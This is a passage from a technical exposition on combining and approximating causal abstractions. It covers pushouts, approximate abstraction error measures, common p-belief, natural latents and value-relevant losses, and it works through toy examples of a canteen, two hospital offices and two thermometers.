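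### Two best answers and no finest one

Call the canteen's supplier X, its mushroom Y and the rash Z. Any model that the kitchen and the allergist share has only one kind of mushroom, although the chance of a rash differs between the suppliers. Suppose we hold the graph fixed at X → Y → Z but allow averages over merged values, always with the same weights. Four shared models are possible:

| Suppliers | Rash and no rash | Correct with the graph X → Y → Z? | Correct if X → Z is also allowed? |
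|---|---|---|---|
| apart | apart | no | yes |
| merged | apart | yes | yes |
| apart | merged | yes | yes |
| merged | merged | yes | yes |

With the graph held fixed, a finest common coarsening would have to be at least as fine as both the model that merges only the suppliers and the model that merges only the outcomes. It would then have to keep the suppliers apart and also keep rash and no rash apart. The only model that does both is in the top row, and it is not a common coarsening. The other two models are each as fine as a common coarsening can be, but they discard different distinctions, so there is no finest common coarsening and no pushout.

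If the modellers allow an arrow from X to Z, the model in the top row is acceptable, and the other three are further coarsenings of it. Allowing the arrow changes the rules about acceptable shared models, but not the pair of models being coarsened.

We can often tell in advance whether a set of rules will cause this trouble. If the common refinement of any two acceptable coarsenings is also acceptable, then two models always have a finest common coarsening. It is the common refinement of all the acceptable coarsenings they share, because this refinement is acceptable, is still a coarsening of both models, and is finer than every other acceptable coarsening they share.

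Exactly consistent merges have this property. If two foods share a class in the refinement, they share a class in both coarsenings, so their outcomes also share a class in both, and therefore in the refinement. Valid clusterings of variables also have it, so the doctors of Ines and Omar had a finest shared clustering even though the ordinary join contained a loop. The canteen rules do not have it, because the common refinement of the two repairs is the top row.

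Madaleno, Pereira and Markham describe a wider set of clusterings for systems that already contain feedback loops, in which a clustering may keep existing loops but not create new ones. They leave the structure of this set to future work.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* offers another explanation of why the canteen fails. It studies when a chain A → B → C remains a chain after values are merged. Unless the mechanisms happen to be tuned to each other, the merged values of B must either all have the same effect on C or occur in fixed proportions whatever the value of A. These are the allergist's and the kitchen's reasons for merging, respectively. The paper defines a separate kind of abstraction for each, and the comparison between the models runs in opposite directions in the two kinds.

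The kitchen's map is not an arrow in a category that has only abstractions based on equal effects, and the allergist's map is not an arrow in one that has only abstractions based on fixed proportions. The two maps can therefore have a pushout only in a category that admits both kinds of abstraction, and even there it may not exist. Lorenz and Tull note that the definition based on equal effects needs a correction, after which it matches a strict notion of theirs in which the map respects each mechanism as well as the model's overall predictions.

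Lorenz and Tull's framework lets the modeller choose a list of *queries*, such as the probabilities of all the variables when somebody sets Z. An abstraction only has to get the listed queries right. If the canteen's list contains only the effect of the supplier on the rash, the model with the extra arrow is acceptable. If the list also contains the effect of replacing a mushroom, the kitchen's brown class is unacceptable even before any joining. None of the six contributions they list concerns combining two abstractions of one model.

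### Pullbacks build a finer model

Other researchers use pushouts and related constructions to combine models into a larger one. In *One Model to Rule Them All*, Englberger and Dhami (2026) define two categories of causal Bayesian networks, which are causal models with probabilistic mechanisms. In the first, the arrows are injective and place a small model inside a larger one. In the second, the arrows are surjective and represent abstractions. Merging two models that share a subsystem is a pushout in the first category. For example, a hospital might model how food affects health, and an employer might model how health affects attendance at work. Gluing the two models along "health" gives a model of all three variables.

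Merging two models that share an *abstraction* is a *pullback*, which is a pushout with all the arrows reversed. Given two models that both map to a third, the pullback is a model that maps to both of them and through which every other such model factors in exactly one way. The natural candidate has a state for every pair of states, one from each model, that map to the same state of the third.

If the ward and the registry lost the detailed model and rebuilt it in this way from their two models and the shared one, the rebuilt model would have eight foods. Safe food has two ward classes and two registry classes, which gives four pairs, and unsafe food gives four more. Six of the eight are f1 to f6, but no meal belongs to the other two, ({f3}, {f1}) and ({f6}, {f4}). Serving ({f6}, {f4}) would make a person mildly ill according to the ward's mechanism and kill them according to the registry's,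 so the rebuilt model also has a fifth outcome, "mildly ill and dead".

If every arrow must be surjective, the two offices' models have no pullback. The rebuilt model has definite mechanisms and maps correctly to both, but it has 8 × 5 = 40 states and the detailed model has only 24. The detailed model also maps to both offices' models, so if the rebuilt model were the pullback, the detailed model would need a surjective map to it, and 24 states cannot cover 40. No other model can be the pullback either, because the rebuilt model would need a map to it that keeps all 40 states apart, so it would also have at least 40 states.

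Englberger and Dhami give sufficient conditions, on the graphs and on the sets of values, for their constructions to exist. A pullback, where it exists, is a finer model that combines what two models contain. We instead want a finest common coarsening, which would be a pushout of abstractions, and the paper's abstract reports none.

A related framework, *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (2025), describes a network of many causal models linked by abstractions. It is also meant to build richer causal knowledge from simpler models, so its links run from coarse to fine.

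### A category in which every pushout exists

By contrast, Mahadevan (2025), in *Topos Causal Models*, claims that every pair of maps between causal models has a pushout. The claim covers all *colimits*, a family of constructions that includes pushouts. A *topos* is a category that behaves much like the category of sets, and in sets all these constructions exist. Mahadevan treats a causal model as a single function F from the background factors U to the variables of interest V, as he also does in *Universal Causal Inference in a Topos* (2025). An arrow from F to another model F′ consists of a function h on background factors and a function g on states, with

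g(F(u)) = F′(h(u)) for every u in U.

Since U and V are sets, we can form the pushout of the background factors and the pushout of the states separately, and this gives a function between the two pushouts. Mahadevan writes out the argument only for pullbacks, but for functions between sets it also works for pushouts.

A pushout built from functions from U to V guarantees agreement only while nobody intervenes, because models with the same function can respond differently to interventions. Suppose that in one model of a boiler, the background factor sets the pressure and the gauge copies the pressure. In another, the background factor sets the gauge and the pressure copies the gauge. In both, the pressure and the reading are high when the background factor is "high" and low when it is "low". The two models are therefore the same function from U to V, and each has an arrow to the other that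 changes nothing. But forcing the gauge up raises the pressure only in the second model. Mahadevan does represent interventions, but as arrows to further models, not as a condition that every arrow must meet.

We could strengthen the definition by including the acts. A model then becomes a function from pairs to states, and an arrow must respect the function for every pair. Pushouts still always exist, because we can merge the pairs and the states separately as before. In the canteen, this gives a correct table of which suppliers lead to a rash for each setting of the background factors. But the table may not split into separate mechanisms for the supplier, the mushroom and the rash along the chain X → Y → Z. To guarantee that pushouts exist, we have to drop the requirement that the result be a structural causal model with a given graph.

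### Recipes for coarse acts

In Rischel and Weichwald's category FinMod, the objects are causal models with finitely many variables and values. An arrow has three parts. The first assigns each detailed variable to a coarse variable, and the second computes each coarse variable's value from the values of the detailed variables assigned to it. The third, the *intervention kernel*, gives, for each coarse value, the probabilities of the detailed values that someone would use to bring it about. If doctors change total cholesterol only by prescribing a few similar diets, the kernel gives, for each total, the probabilities of the LDL and HDL levels those diets produce.

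Arrows in FinMod can be inexact. An arrow's error is the worst mismatch between the coarse prediction and the result of following the recipe in the detailed model. When two arrows are composed, the error is at most the sum of their errors, so the arrows with zero error form a category of their own. A search for exact shared models has to stay inside this smaller category, because in FinMod as a whole, two models with the same variables and values but opposite predictions have arrows both ways.

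Recipes make a pushout harder to obtain, because the two routes from the detailed model must agree on how to carry out each shared act. Suppose the ward carries out "serve {f4,f5}" by always serving f4, and the registry carries out "serve {f5,f6}" by always serving f6. They need a recipe for "serve unsafe food" that both can follow. A mixture of half f4 and half f6 works, and so does one of nine-tenths f4 and one-tenth f6. These mixtures give two shared models with identical classes, but neither can be the pushout, because an arrow between them would have to turn one mixture into the other, and no such arrow exists.

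If each office instead serves foods as often as people choose them, the ward's recipe fixes the ratio of f4 to f5 and the registry's fixes the ratio of f5 to f6. With the frequencies used earlier, "serve unsafe food" must then mean serving f4 in 48.75% of cases, f5 in 2.5% and f6 in 48.75%.

Recipes can also contradict each other. Two chemists stock four brands of the same painkiller. One groups brands 1 and 2, and brands 3 and 4, and hands out the brands in each group equally often. The other groups brands 2 and 3, which she hands out equally often, and brands 4 and 1, handing out brand 4 twice as often as brand 1. A shared recipe for "give a painkiller" would have to use all four brands equally often and also use brand 4 twice as often as brand 1. So the chemists have no common coarsening in this category, not even the trivial one. This could not happen if both had taken their proportions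 from the same sales records.

### Testing a given pair

For two models with finitely many states, these steps settle the matter:

1. Decide which shared models are acceptable. May they use averages, and with what weights? May they cluster variables, or add arrows?
2. List the pairs of states that can occur together, including those that only an intervention can produce, and the pairs of acts that a single physical act carries out.
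3. Join the classes that the list connects, and apply the two-route test to the result. If the join passes and is acceptable, it is the finest common coarsening and the pushout, and the search is over.
4. If it doesn't, find the acceptable models among the further coarsenings of the join. A finest common coarsening exists exactly when one of these is finer than all the others.
5. If the abstraction maps come with recipes for coarse acts, check that the two models' recipes allow exactly one shared recipe for each act.

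Step 4 can be long because the number of partitions grows rapidly with the number of states, so it is often quicker to look for a counterexample. Take two acceptable coarsenings, neither finer than the other, and form their common refinement. Any finest common coarsening must be at least as fine as that refinement and at least as coarse as the join, so only the partitions between the two need checking. In the canteen, the refinement and the join are the same model, so a single failed test proves that the kitchen and the allergist have no finest common coarsening with the original graph.

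## Accepting a shared model that is only approximately right

A single rare state can make the exact shared model lose a distinction that both original models make. In the foods example, people choose f5 for one meal in a hundred, but f5 is the only link between the offices' classes for f4 and their classes for f6, so the exact shared model puts f4 and f6 together as "unsafe". If the offices ignore f5, the unsafe foods split into a group around f4 and a group around f6. If they also ignore severe illness, which only f5 causes, the outcomes split in the same way, and death is again separate from mild illness.

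In the resulting approximate model, safe food leaves people well, sickening food makes them mildly ill, and lethal food kills them. The ward translates its class {f4,f5} as lethal and its emergency class {y3,y4} as dead. The registry translates {f5,f6} as sickening and {y2,y3} as mildly ill. Each translation passes the two-route test, so neither office can find an error by checking its own model. They find the error only when they compare their records of f5, which the ward records as a lethal meal and a death, and the registry as a sickening meal and a mild illness.

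The offices disagree on 1% of meals when people choose their own food, but on every meal when a cook serves f5. So how rare a state is when nobody intervenes does not limit the error when somebody brings that state about.

### Choosing which overlaps to cut

To build an approximate model, the offices weight each line of the overlap graph by the probability of the states it stands for. They then cut some lines and take the connected components of what remains. Their labels can now disagree only about states on a cut line, so the total weight of the cut lines is an upper limit on how often they disagree. The lightest set of lines whose removal leaves no path between two given classes is called a *minimum cut*, and standard network-flow algorithms find it. On the chain of unsafe foods, cutting any one line is enough. The lightest is the line for f5, which weighs 0.01, while the lines for f4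 and f6 weigh 0.195 each.

Dropping every line below some weight avoids the search, but it can discard too much because many light lines can add up. For example, one of the two thermometers rounds down and the other rounds to the nearest degree. If all temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees are equally common, the graph has 200 lines and each weighs 0.5%. A threshold of 1% would remove all of them, and the thermometers would have no labels in common. Cutting only the line for temperatures between 49.5 and 50 leaves two components, "hot" and "cold", and the thermometers then disagree 0.5% of the time. Since all the lines weigh the same, the owners have to choose where to cut based on what they want to use the word "hot" for.

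Cuts in causes and effects also have to match. If the offices cut the line for y3 but not the one for f5, "unsafe food" has no definite outcome, because one food in it kills and another makes people mildly ill. If they cut only the line for f5, the model is consistent but predicts "not well" for both groups, so it doesn't distinguish death from mild illness.

Finally, the offices list the interventions they care about, state how somebody would carry out each one, and measure the error for each. The weights in the first step can't replace this step, because they describe only how often each state occurs.

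### Measuring the error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. One of their examples is a climate model that Chalupka and colleagues learned from wind and sea-temperature data over the Pacific. One of the model's few temperature states matches El Niño, but its predictions only approximate the outcomes.

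To measure such a gap, the modeller first chooses a distance d between states of the coarse model. We then compare the two routes from a detailed act to a coarse outcome, as in the exact test, but record how far apart they end. With L, H, σ and ω as before, the error is

d_τ(L, H) = min over σ of the max over u and i of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(σ(u), ω(i))).

The maximum runs over every setting u of the background factors and every allowed intervention i. The minimum means we use the most favourable translation of the background factors. The error is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact.

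To bring out the disagreement between the ward and the registry, we use a map in which the ward labels the food and the registry labels the outcome, as happens when the ward makes a forecast and the registry later checks it. Let the distance between two coarse states be 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. For five of the six foods, the model's prediction matches the registry's record. For do(F=f5), the ward labels the food lethal, so the model predicts a death, but the registry records a mild illness. The error is therefore 1, the largest possible.

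Beckers and colleagues also define versions for models with probabilities. One averages the distance over the background factors, which doesn't help here because do(F=f5) overrides those factors. Another gives the probability, under the worst intervention, that the distance is at least β. This suits a modeller who can tolerate many small errors but few large ones.

Their last version drops the assumption that the worst detailed intervention matters most. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't normally do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. The modeller can therefore state how likely each detailed act is, given the coarse one, much as projected abstractions do. Suppose a person who asks for lethal food gets f4 or f5 in their usual proportions. The food is then f5 in 4.9% of cases (0.01/0.205), and the error falls from 1 to 0.049.

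Rischel and Weichwald object to having to choose a distance, because a modeller who has just invented the coarse variables must already say how much each of them matters. They add that if the modeller knows what the model is for, it is simpler to judge the actions it leads to. They propose a measure from information theory, based on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If a fair coin decides whether an outcome is drawn from the model's distribution or the real one, this divergence is the average number of bits of information the outcome gives about the coin toss. Its square root is a distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

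| What happens | How often the forecast and the registry's record differ | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 1% | 0.07 |
| Somebody asks for lethal food and gets f4 or f5 in the usual proportions | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| Somebody serves f5 | 100% | 1 |

In the middle row the divergence itself is only 0.025 bits, so a person shown one outcome could hardly guess whether it came from the model or from a real meal. The distance of 0.16 would be the same if the confusion were between being well and being mildly ill. Someone who cut f5 to recover the distinction between death and mild illness should therefore prefer a distance they choose themselves, which can give that distinction more weight. If death and mild illness are set 10 apart, the error in the middle row is 0.49.

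### Errors that add up

Modellers often simplify in stages, so they want a measure of error under which the total is no more than the sum of the errors of the stages. Rischel and Weichwald show that not every measure has this property, using a model of a room with two air conditioners and a thermometer. They first remove the influence of the second air conditioner and then that of the first. They start by measuring error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution departs from another. When somebody sets both machines to their highest setting, the error is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together, more than twice the sum. The detailed model puts the temperature above the lowest value in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01%. They also construct cases in which the error of each step is arbitrarily small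 and the total is arbitrarily large.

The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this. The same two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the composed map has an error of 0.37. This is less than their sum, 0.42, as the bound for composed maps in the category FinMod requires.

If the ward's own model has an error of at most 0.1 relative to the detailed one, and simplifying it adds an error of 0.05, the result is within 0.15 of the detailed model. But the two offices can't use this bound to check each other. Both of their translations into the three-food model have zero error, so the errors sum to zero along each route, yet the two routes give f5 different labels.

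When the modeller chooses the distances, the error bound depends on whether abstraction or approximation comes first. Beckers and colleagues prove that if an exact abstraction is followed by an approximation with error α, the total error is at most α. In the other order the bound is kα, where k is the largest factor by which the abstraction map stretches a distance. Suppose a detailed model predicts severe illness for a patient who dies, and the modeller sets neighbouring grades of illness 1 apart. The registry's map turns this into a confusion between death and mild illness. If those are 10 apart in the coarse model, an error of 1 becomes an error of 10.

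### Testing the measures on systems with known answers

A measure is useful only if it separates good models from bad ones, which is hard to check because usually nobody knows which models are good. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore built ten simulated systems whose correct high-level models are known. These include a gas of interacting particles, with the gas laws as its coarse model; a population of individual predators and prey, with the standard equations for their numbers; a gene network; and the MOS 6502 processor, simulated down to its transistors. For each system, they wrote the abstraction map by hand and made broken versions of the model or the map. They then tested more than thirty measures on the valid and invalid pairs.

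Measures that compare only outputs, sensitivity to inputs, or the information in internal states did not separate the pairs reliably. Measures based on interventions did much better, but some were still not good enough. Six further experiments used small models with a single hidden fault, such as a wrong intermediate variable whose error a later equation cancels. In one, a variable can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 but takes only 0 and 2 without intervention, and the faulty account is wrong only about the value 1. Two offices whose records contain no f5 are in the same situation.

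Only the researchers' own measure, the *Causal Abstraction Error*, detected all six faults. It samples interventions at random, compares the coarse model's prediction with the translated result of the detailed model, and averages the differences. It also tests *faithfulness*, which here, unlike in the study of cholesterol, means that the variables the coarse model omits have no effect. The researchers test this by disturbing the omitted variables and looking for changes in the output. Without this step, the measure missed two faults: a hidden resource that influences the populations and a backup path that switches on only when two omitted variables differ.

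The evidence for faithfulness testing is narrower than the number of systems suggests, because only two of the ten, the gene network and a logic circuit, have omitted variables to disturb. The researchers also designed the winning measure and the faults. They acknowledge that others could dispute their choices and that future versions should include systems from other people.

Méloux and colleagues found that 30 random interventions were usually enough to expose an invalid model, although the gas needed more. In a separate test, they gave a small neural network a coarse model that was wrong only when the first item in a list was the smallest. The error became rarer as the list grew, and the number of interventions needed to find it rose in proportion. An error that affects a fraction p of cases takes on the order of 1/p interventions to find.

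Whether the ward and the registry accept the approximate model can depend on how they draw their test meals. Thirty meals at the usual frequencies have only a 26% chance of including f5, and the offices would need about 300 for a 95% chance. If they serve each of the six foods equally often, they need only 17. The choice also affects the model's score. The benchmark expects a valid model to score at most 0.10 and an invalid one at least 0.15. If the offices intervene only on the food and count each wrong forecast as 1, the approximate model passes with 0.01 at the usual frequencies but fails with 0.17 when each food is equally likely.

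This measure also adds up over stages, provided the sampling at each level matches the level below. Under that condition, Méloux and colleagues prove a bound like the one above, with the difference between two distributions measured by their *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. For example, serving the six foods equally often makes the ward's four classes come up in the proportions 2:1:2:1, so the ward would have to sample its classes in those proportions. Rischel and Weichwald's bound doesn't need this match because it takes the worst case at every stage.

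The study tests one coarse model against one detailed model. It doesn't test whether two coarse models of the same system agree. Neither office could have found the problem with f5 by computing the Causal Abstraction Error of its own translation.

### Common p-belief

Economists have studied a problem similar to the two offices', in which two people almost share a piece of knowledge. Ann sees the ward's food classes and Bob sees the registry's. When the meal is f4, Ann is 95% sure of it and Bob is certain, but it is not common knowledge between them.

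*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a probability p. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) explains that an event is *common p-belief* if each person gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. A second definition avoids the endless list. An event E is *p-evident* if, whenever E is true, each person gives it a probability of at least p. An event C is then common p-belief in a state if some p-evident event E is true there and, whenever E is true, each person gives C a probability of at least p.

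When the meal is f4, we can take E to be "the meal was f4". Both give it at least 95%, so it is common 0.95-belief. When the meal is f6, the roles are reversed and "the meal was f6" is common 0.95-belief. So for 99% of meals, any distinction the approximate model draws is also common 0.95-belief. When the meal is f5, each gives the true meal only 4.9%, so there is no common 0.95-belief about whether it belongs with f4 or f6.

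Aumann's theorem has a version for this weaker notion, common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet found and Neeman later refined. If people start from the same probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule on private observations, and have common p-belief of each other's resulting probabilities for some event, then those probabilities differ by at most 1 − p (Pacuit and Yang, 2025, *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures*).

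To prove this, let E be the p-evident event behind the common belief, and let x be the probability of the disputed event given E. In every one of Ann's classes that meets E, she assigns the disputed event the same probability, a, and E makes up at least a share p of the class. So a is a mixture of x, with weight at least p, and some unknown number between 0 and 1, which puts a between px and px + (1 − p). Bob's probability lies in the same range for the same reason, so the two probabilities differ by at most 1 − p.

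Ann and Bob reach this limit exactly. If the meal was f5 and both are asked for the probability that it was f4 or f5, Ann says 100% and Bob says 4.9%. Their probabilities are common p-belief only for p up to 0.049, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 0.951, which is the gap between their answers. If the meal was f4 and they are asked for the probability that it was f4, the theorem allows a gap of up to 0.049, and their answers differ by that amount.

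Rare disagreement is not enough for common p-belief. The two thermometers disagree about "hot" only 0.5% of the time, but even at 90 degrees it is not common p-belief that the water is hot for any p above one half. Each reading covers two half-degree intervals, and the other thermometer groups each of these with its neighbour on the other side. If an evident event includes part of one interval but none of its neighbour, a person whose reading covers both gives the event a probability of at most one half. For a larger p, the event must therefore extend from each interval to the next, down to freezing, where neither person believes that the water is hot. Cutting f5 works much better because f5 is only a small part of each class it belongs to. A modeller who wants common belief should check these shares as well as the total weight of the cut.

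The theorem also gives no protection against two offices with different probabilities. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* reports the objection that people filter what they see through different models of the world from birth, so they never all had the same information. This objection applies to anyone with their own model. The paper also reports a test for whether a common starting point exists, based on whether some bet looks good to every player from their own private viewpoint. The ward has a more basic difficulty because it files f4 and f5 together, so its own records can't show that f5 makes up 4.9% of the class. It can learn the figure only from the registry or from a detailed model.

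### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. The agents could be people from different cultures, scientists with different theories, or people and AI systems. A *latent variable* is something that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't directly observed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, may predict the same observations using quite different latent variables.

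A latent variable Λ *mediates* between two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2, if they are independent once Λ is known. It is *redundant* if each of X1 and X2 is enough on its own to work out Λ. A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a good approximate example. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a close estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about a distant one.

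The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give X1 and X2 the same joint distribution, and that each agent's latent variable mediates between X1 and X2. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Her variable must be a natural latent because Bob could use X1 itself as his latent variable, since X1 and X2 are trivially independent once X1 is known, and he could equally use X2. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition for a natural latent.

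For the other direction, suppose Bob's Λ mediates and Alice's variable is a function of X1. Once Λ is known, X2 gives no further information about X1, and so none about Alice's variable. But X2 alone determines her variable, so Λ must determine it too. If X2 determines it only approximately, leaving ε bits of uncertainty, then Λ leaves at most ε bits.

Wentworth and Lorell give a more general bound, which is the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. In their numerical example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. Once we know the second batch, the first result has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the general bound, the coin's bias therefore determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits. They leave it to the reader to tighten this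 to 0.058.

To apply this to the offices, let X1 be the ward's food class and X2 the registry's. Suppose a poison centre fully explains the link between the two sets of records by a toxin that neither office measures. Both offices can compute "safe or unsafe" exactly, so the toxin must determine it exactly. The registry is uncertain about the ward's three-valued label only when the registry's own class is {f5,f6}, so its average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, which happens to equal the figure for the coin. If the poison centre knows the toxin, it is therefore uncertain about at most 0.058 of the 1.37 bits in the ward's label.

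Cutting f5 also brings the label closer to being a natural latent. "Safe or unsafe" leaves 0.49 bits of the dependence between the offices' records unexplained, while the three-valued label leaves 0.15, all of it among the safe foods. On the thermometers, the translation of "hot" does even better in one respect, because the second thermometer leaves only 0.01 bits of doubt about whether the first shows 50 or more. Common p-belief still fails there for every p above one half, because it requires a limit on the doubt wherever the evident event is true, whereas natural latents average the doubt over all temperatures. But "hot" is far from a natural latent, because it leaves unexplained about 4.7 of the 5.7 bits that the readings share.

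Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, either exact or approximate to within a given error. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given everything that each of them alone determines with certainty, which is the case where their common information equals their mutual information. Dividing the observations differently can help. The bias of a die is a poor natural latent for 1,000 rolls treated as separate observables, because the proven bound on the error grows with the number of observables. It is much better when the first 500 rolls and the last 500 are treated as two observables. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the observations. If Bob's variable leaves part of the dependence between the observables unexplained, that part is added to the error.

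All of these guarantees concern the distribution Alice and Bob agree on, which an intervention changes. At the usual frequencies, a registry clerk who files a meal under {f5,f6} can tell the ward it was sickening and be right 95% of the time. If the canteen starts to serve f5 as often as f6, the same entry leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the ward's label. If it serves f5 and never f6, the uncertainty disappears, but the ward's label is always "lethal", so the clerk's old translation is wrong for every such meal.

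## Working out which value-relevant distinctions are lost

The model that the ward and the registry share puts a mild stomach upset and a death in one class, "not well". This loses nothing that matters to a caterer who gives the same refund to every customer who falls ill, but it loses a good deal that matters to the customer. To work out what each of them loses, we need a *value function*, which gives each state of the detailed model a number for how good it is. Suppose being well is worth 0, mild illness −1, severe illness −10 and death −100, whatever the person ate. A difference between two states is *value-relevant* if the function gives them different numbers.

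### Auditing the shared model

To audit the shared model, we first write down the value of every detailed state. Then, for each *cell*, the set of all detailed states that the shared model maps to the same state, we check whether every state in it has the same value. If not, we list the pairs that differ.

The shared model has four cells. In the two cells where the person is well, every state is worth 0. Each of the other two contains nine states, three foods by three outcomes, and 27 of its 36 pairs differ in value. Because the food itself carries no value here, all of these come down to three pairs of outcomes:

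| Pair of outcomes | Gap in value | Ward's model | Registry's model | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and severe illness (y2, y3) | 9 | separates | merges | merges |
| Severe illness and death (y3, y4) | 90 | merges | separates | merges |
| Mild illness and death (y2, y4) | 99 | separates | separates | merges |

The largest gap is in the last row, and neither office merges that pair in its own model.

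The values have to be assigned to the detailed states because neither office can assign accurate values to its own classes. The ward would have to give {y3,y4} a single value, which would be −95.6 if it averaged at the usual frequencies. The registry would get −1.4 for {y2,y3} in the same way. A severely ill person belongs to both classes but should be valued at −10. If no detailed model exists, the offices can instead value each pair of corresponding classes. Only a severely ill person is in both {y3,y4} and {y2,y3}, so that pair gets −10.

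The shared model keeps every quantity that both offices can compute exactly, including the value if both can compute it. The audit can therefore find a loss only if at least one office already merges states that differ in value.

### Necessary losses and optional ones

Every common coarsening merges whatever the join merges, so the offices lose the distinctions within these three pairs whichever shared model they adopt. Such losses are *necessary*. The join passes the two-route test, so no other loss is necessary. The trivial model would also lose the difference between well and ill, but the offices can avoid that loss by adopting the join.

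The canteen, where the supplier affects the rash only through the mushroom, is less simple. With the original graph, the kitchen and the allergist have two best coarsenings and no finest one. Both merge all the kinds of mushroom, so that loss is necessary. One also merges the two suppliers, and the other merges rash with no rash. These losses are *optional* because each occurs in only one of the best models. In general, to find the necessary losses, we list the pairs that each best model merges and keep the pairs that are on every list.

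Suppose a rash is worth −12 and nothing else matters. The audit then favours the model that merges the suppliers, because it still separates rash from no rash. But that model cannot represent a manager's choice between suppliers, even though the expected value per meal is −4 with x1 and −3 with x2. The other model represents the choice but gives no reason to prefer either supplier. A manager who relies on either model and picks by coin toss loses 0.5 per meal on average compared with always choosing x2. The audit of states can therefore find no value-relevant loss in a model that cannot guide the decision, so the decision needs a separate check.

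### Three measures of the loss

The simplest measure is the *spread* of a cell, its highest value minus its lowest. For "not well" the spread is 99. The spread is the largest error anyone could make by treating the cell as uniform, and it can be calculated without probabilities.

The second is the *expected variance* of the value given the cell. The variance within a cell is the average squared distance of the values from their mean, and we average it over the cells according to how often each occurs:

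expected variance = the sum of P(C) × Var(value | C) over all cells C.

At the usual frequencies, 48.75% of people who are not well have died, 2.5% are severely ill and 48.75% are mildly ill. The mean value of their outcomes is −49.5, and the variance is about 2,429. Since 40% of people are not well, the expected variance given whether a person is well is about 972. The total variance over all meals is 1,559, so the shared model leaves about 62% of it unexplained.

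The third measure is *regret*, the value of the best available act minus the value of the act an agent chooses using the model. Suppose the agent must serve either f4 or f6. In the shared model both are "serve unsafe food" and both lead to "not well", so the agent is indifferent. Choosing at random gives −50.5 on average, while f6 gives −1, so the expected regret is 49.5. With either the ward's model or the registry's, the agent would have served f6, because the ward's model predicts an emergency from f4 and mild illness from f6, and the registry's predicts death from f4 and illness from f6.

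| Model | Largest spread | Expected variance | Expected regret, f4 or f6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 90 | 77 | 0 |
| Registry | 9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shared | 99 | 972 | 49.5 |

The measures can give different results. If people ate f4 only once in a million meals and ate f6 for all the other unsafe ones, the expected variance would fall to about 0.01, but the spread would still be 99, and so would the loss from serving f4 by mistake. Regret also depends on which foods are offered. For example, an agent with the shared model makes no mistake when choosing between f3 and f4.

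Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, split the error in an act's expected reward into the two-route error, e, and the *reward discrepancy*, s, which is the distortion from replacing detailed outcomes with coarse ones. The act's detailed and coarse expected rewards differ by at most e + s. In the shared model, e is zero. Valuing "not well" at −50.5, the midpoint of −1 and −100, minimizes the worst distortion but still leaves s at 49.5, half the spread. Passing the two-route test therefore puts no limit on s.

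They also show that an exact abstraction may not map the best act in the detailed model to the best act in the coarse one. For example, a treatment might be 1 or 0, with an outcome that copies it, where outcome 1 means cured. If the coarse model swaps both labels, it still passes the two-route test. But someone who assumes that outcome 1 is still the good one will choose coarse treatment 1, which is detailed treatment 0, and nobody will be cured. Requiring the map to preserve the order of outcomes prevents this, although the best act can still change if the coarse outcomes have different numerical values.

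### How tolerable merges add up

The spread of 99 is the sum of the two gaps that the offices accepted separately, 9 and 90. A bound of this kind holds for any two models. Let s and t be the best and worst states in one cell of the join. Because they are in the same component, a chain of states s = s₀, s₁, …, sₙ = t connects them, and either Model 1 or Model 2 merges each state with the next. The difference between the ends can't exceed the sum of the differences along the way, so

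|U(s) − U(t)| ≤ |U(s₀) − U(s₁)| + |U(s₁) − U(s₂)| + … + |U(sₙ₋₁) − U(sₙ)|,

where U is the value function. If no merge costs more than δ, a chain of n merges costs at most nδ.

The foods reach the bound because their values fall steadily along the chain, but values don't always do so. A patient who dreads severe illness more than death might value mild illness at −1, severe illness at −100 and death at −10. The merges then join values that differ by 99 and 90, which add up to 189, but mild illness and death are only 9 apart and the spread of the cell is 99.

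Long chains of merges can turn small errors into a large one. Suppose each degree of water temperature adds 1 to the damage of a scald. Each reading on the two thermometers that round differently covers a range of one degree, so neither owner misjudges the damage by more than 1. But the thermometers' join merges 0 degrees with 100 through about 200 such steps, so its spread in damage is 100. Two offices therefore need to do more than check their own merges against a tolerance. They need to apply the tolerance to every pair of states in each joined cell, or divide it by the length of the longest chain.

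### Blackwell's theorem

The shared model did worse than both originals on f4 and f6 because it is coarser. The statistician David Blackwell proved that coarsening what a decision maker sees never helps, whatever the decision.

An *experiment*, in his sense, is anything that produces a signal with probabilities that depend on the true state. A clerk's label for a meal is one. A second experiment is a *garbling* of the first if somebody could produce its signals by looking only at the first one's signals, perhaps with the help of dice:

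σ′(d′ | s) = the sum of κ(d, d′) × σ(d | s) over all signals d.

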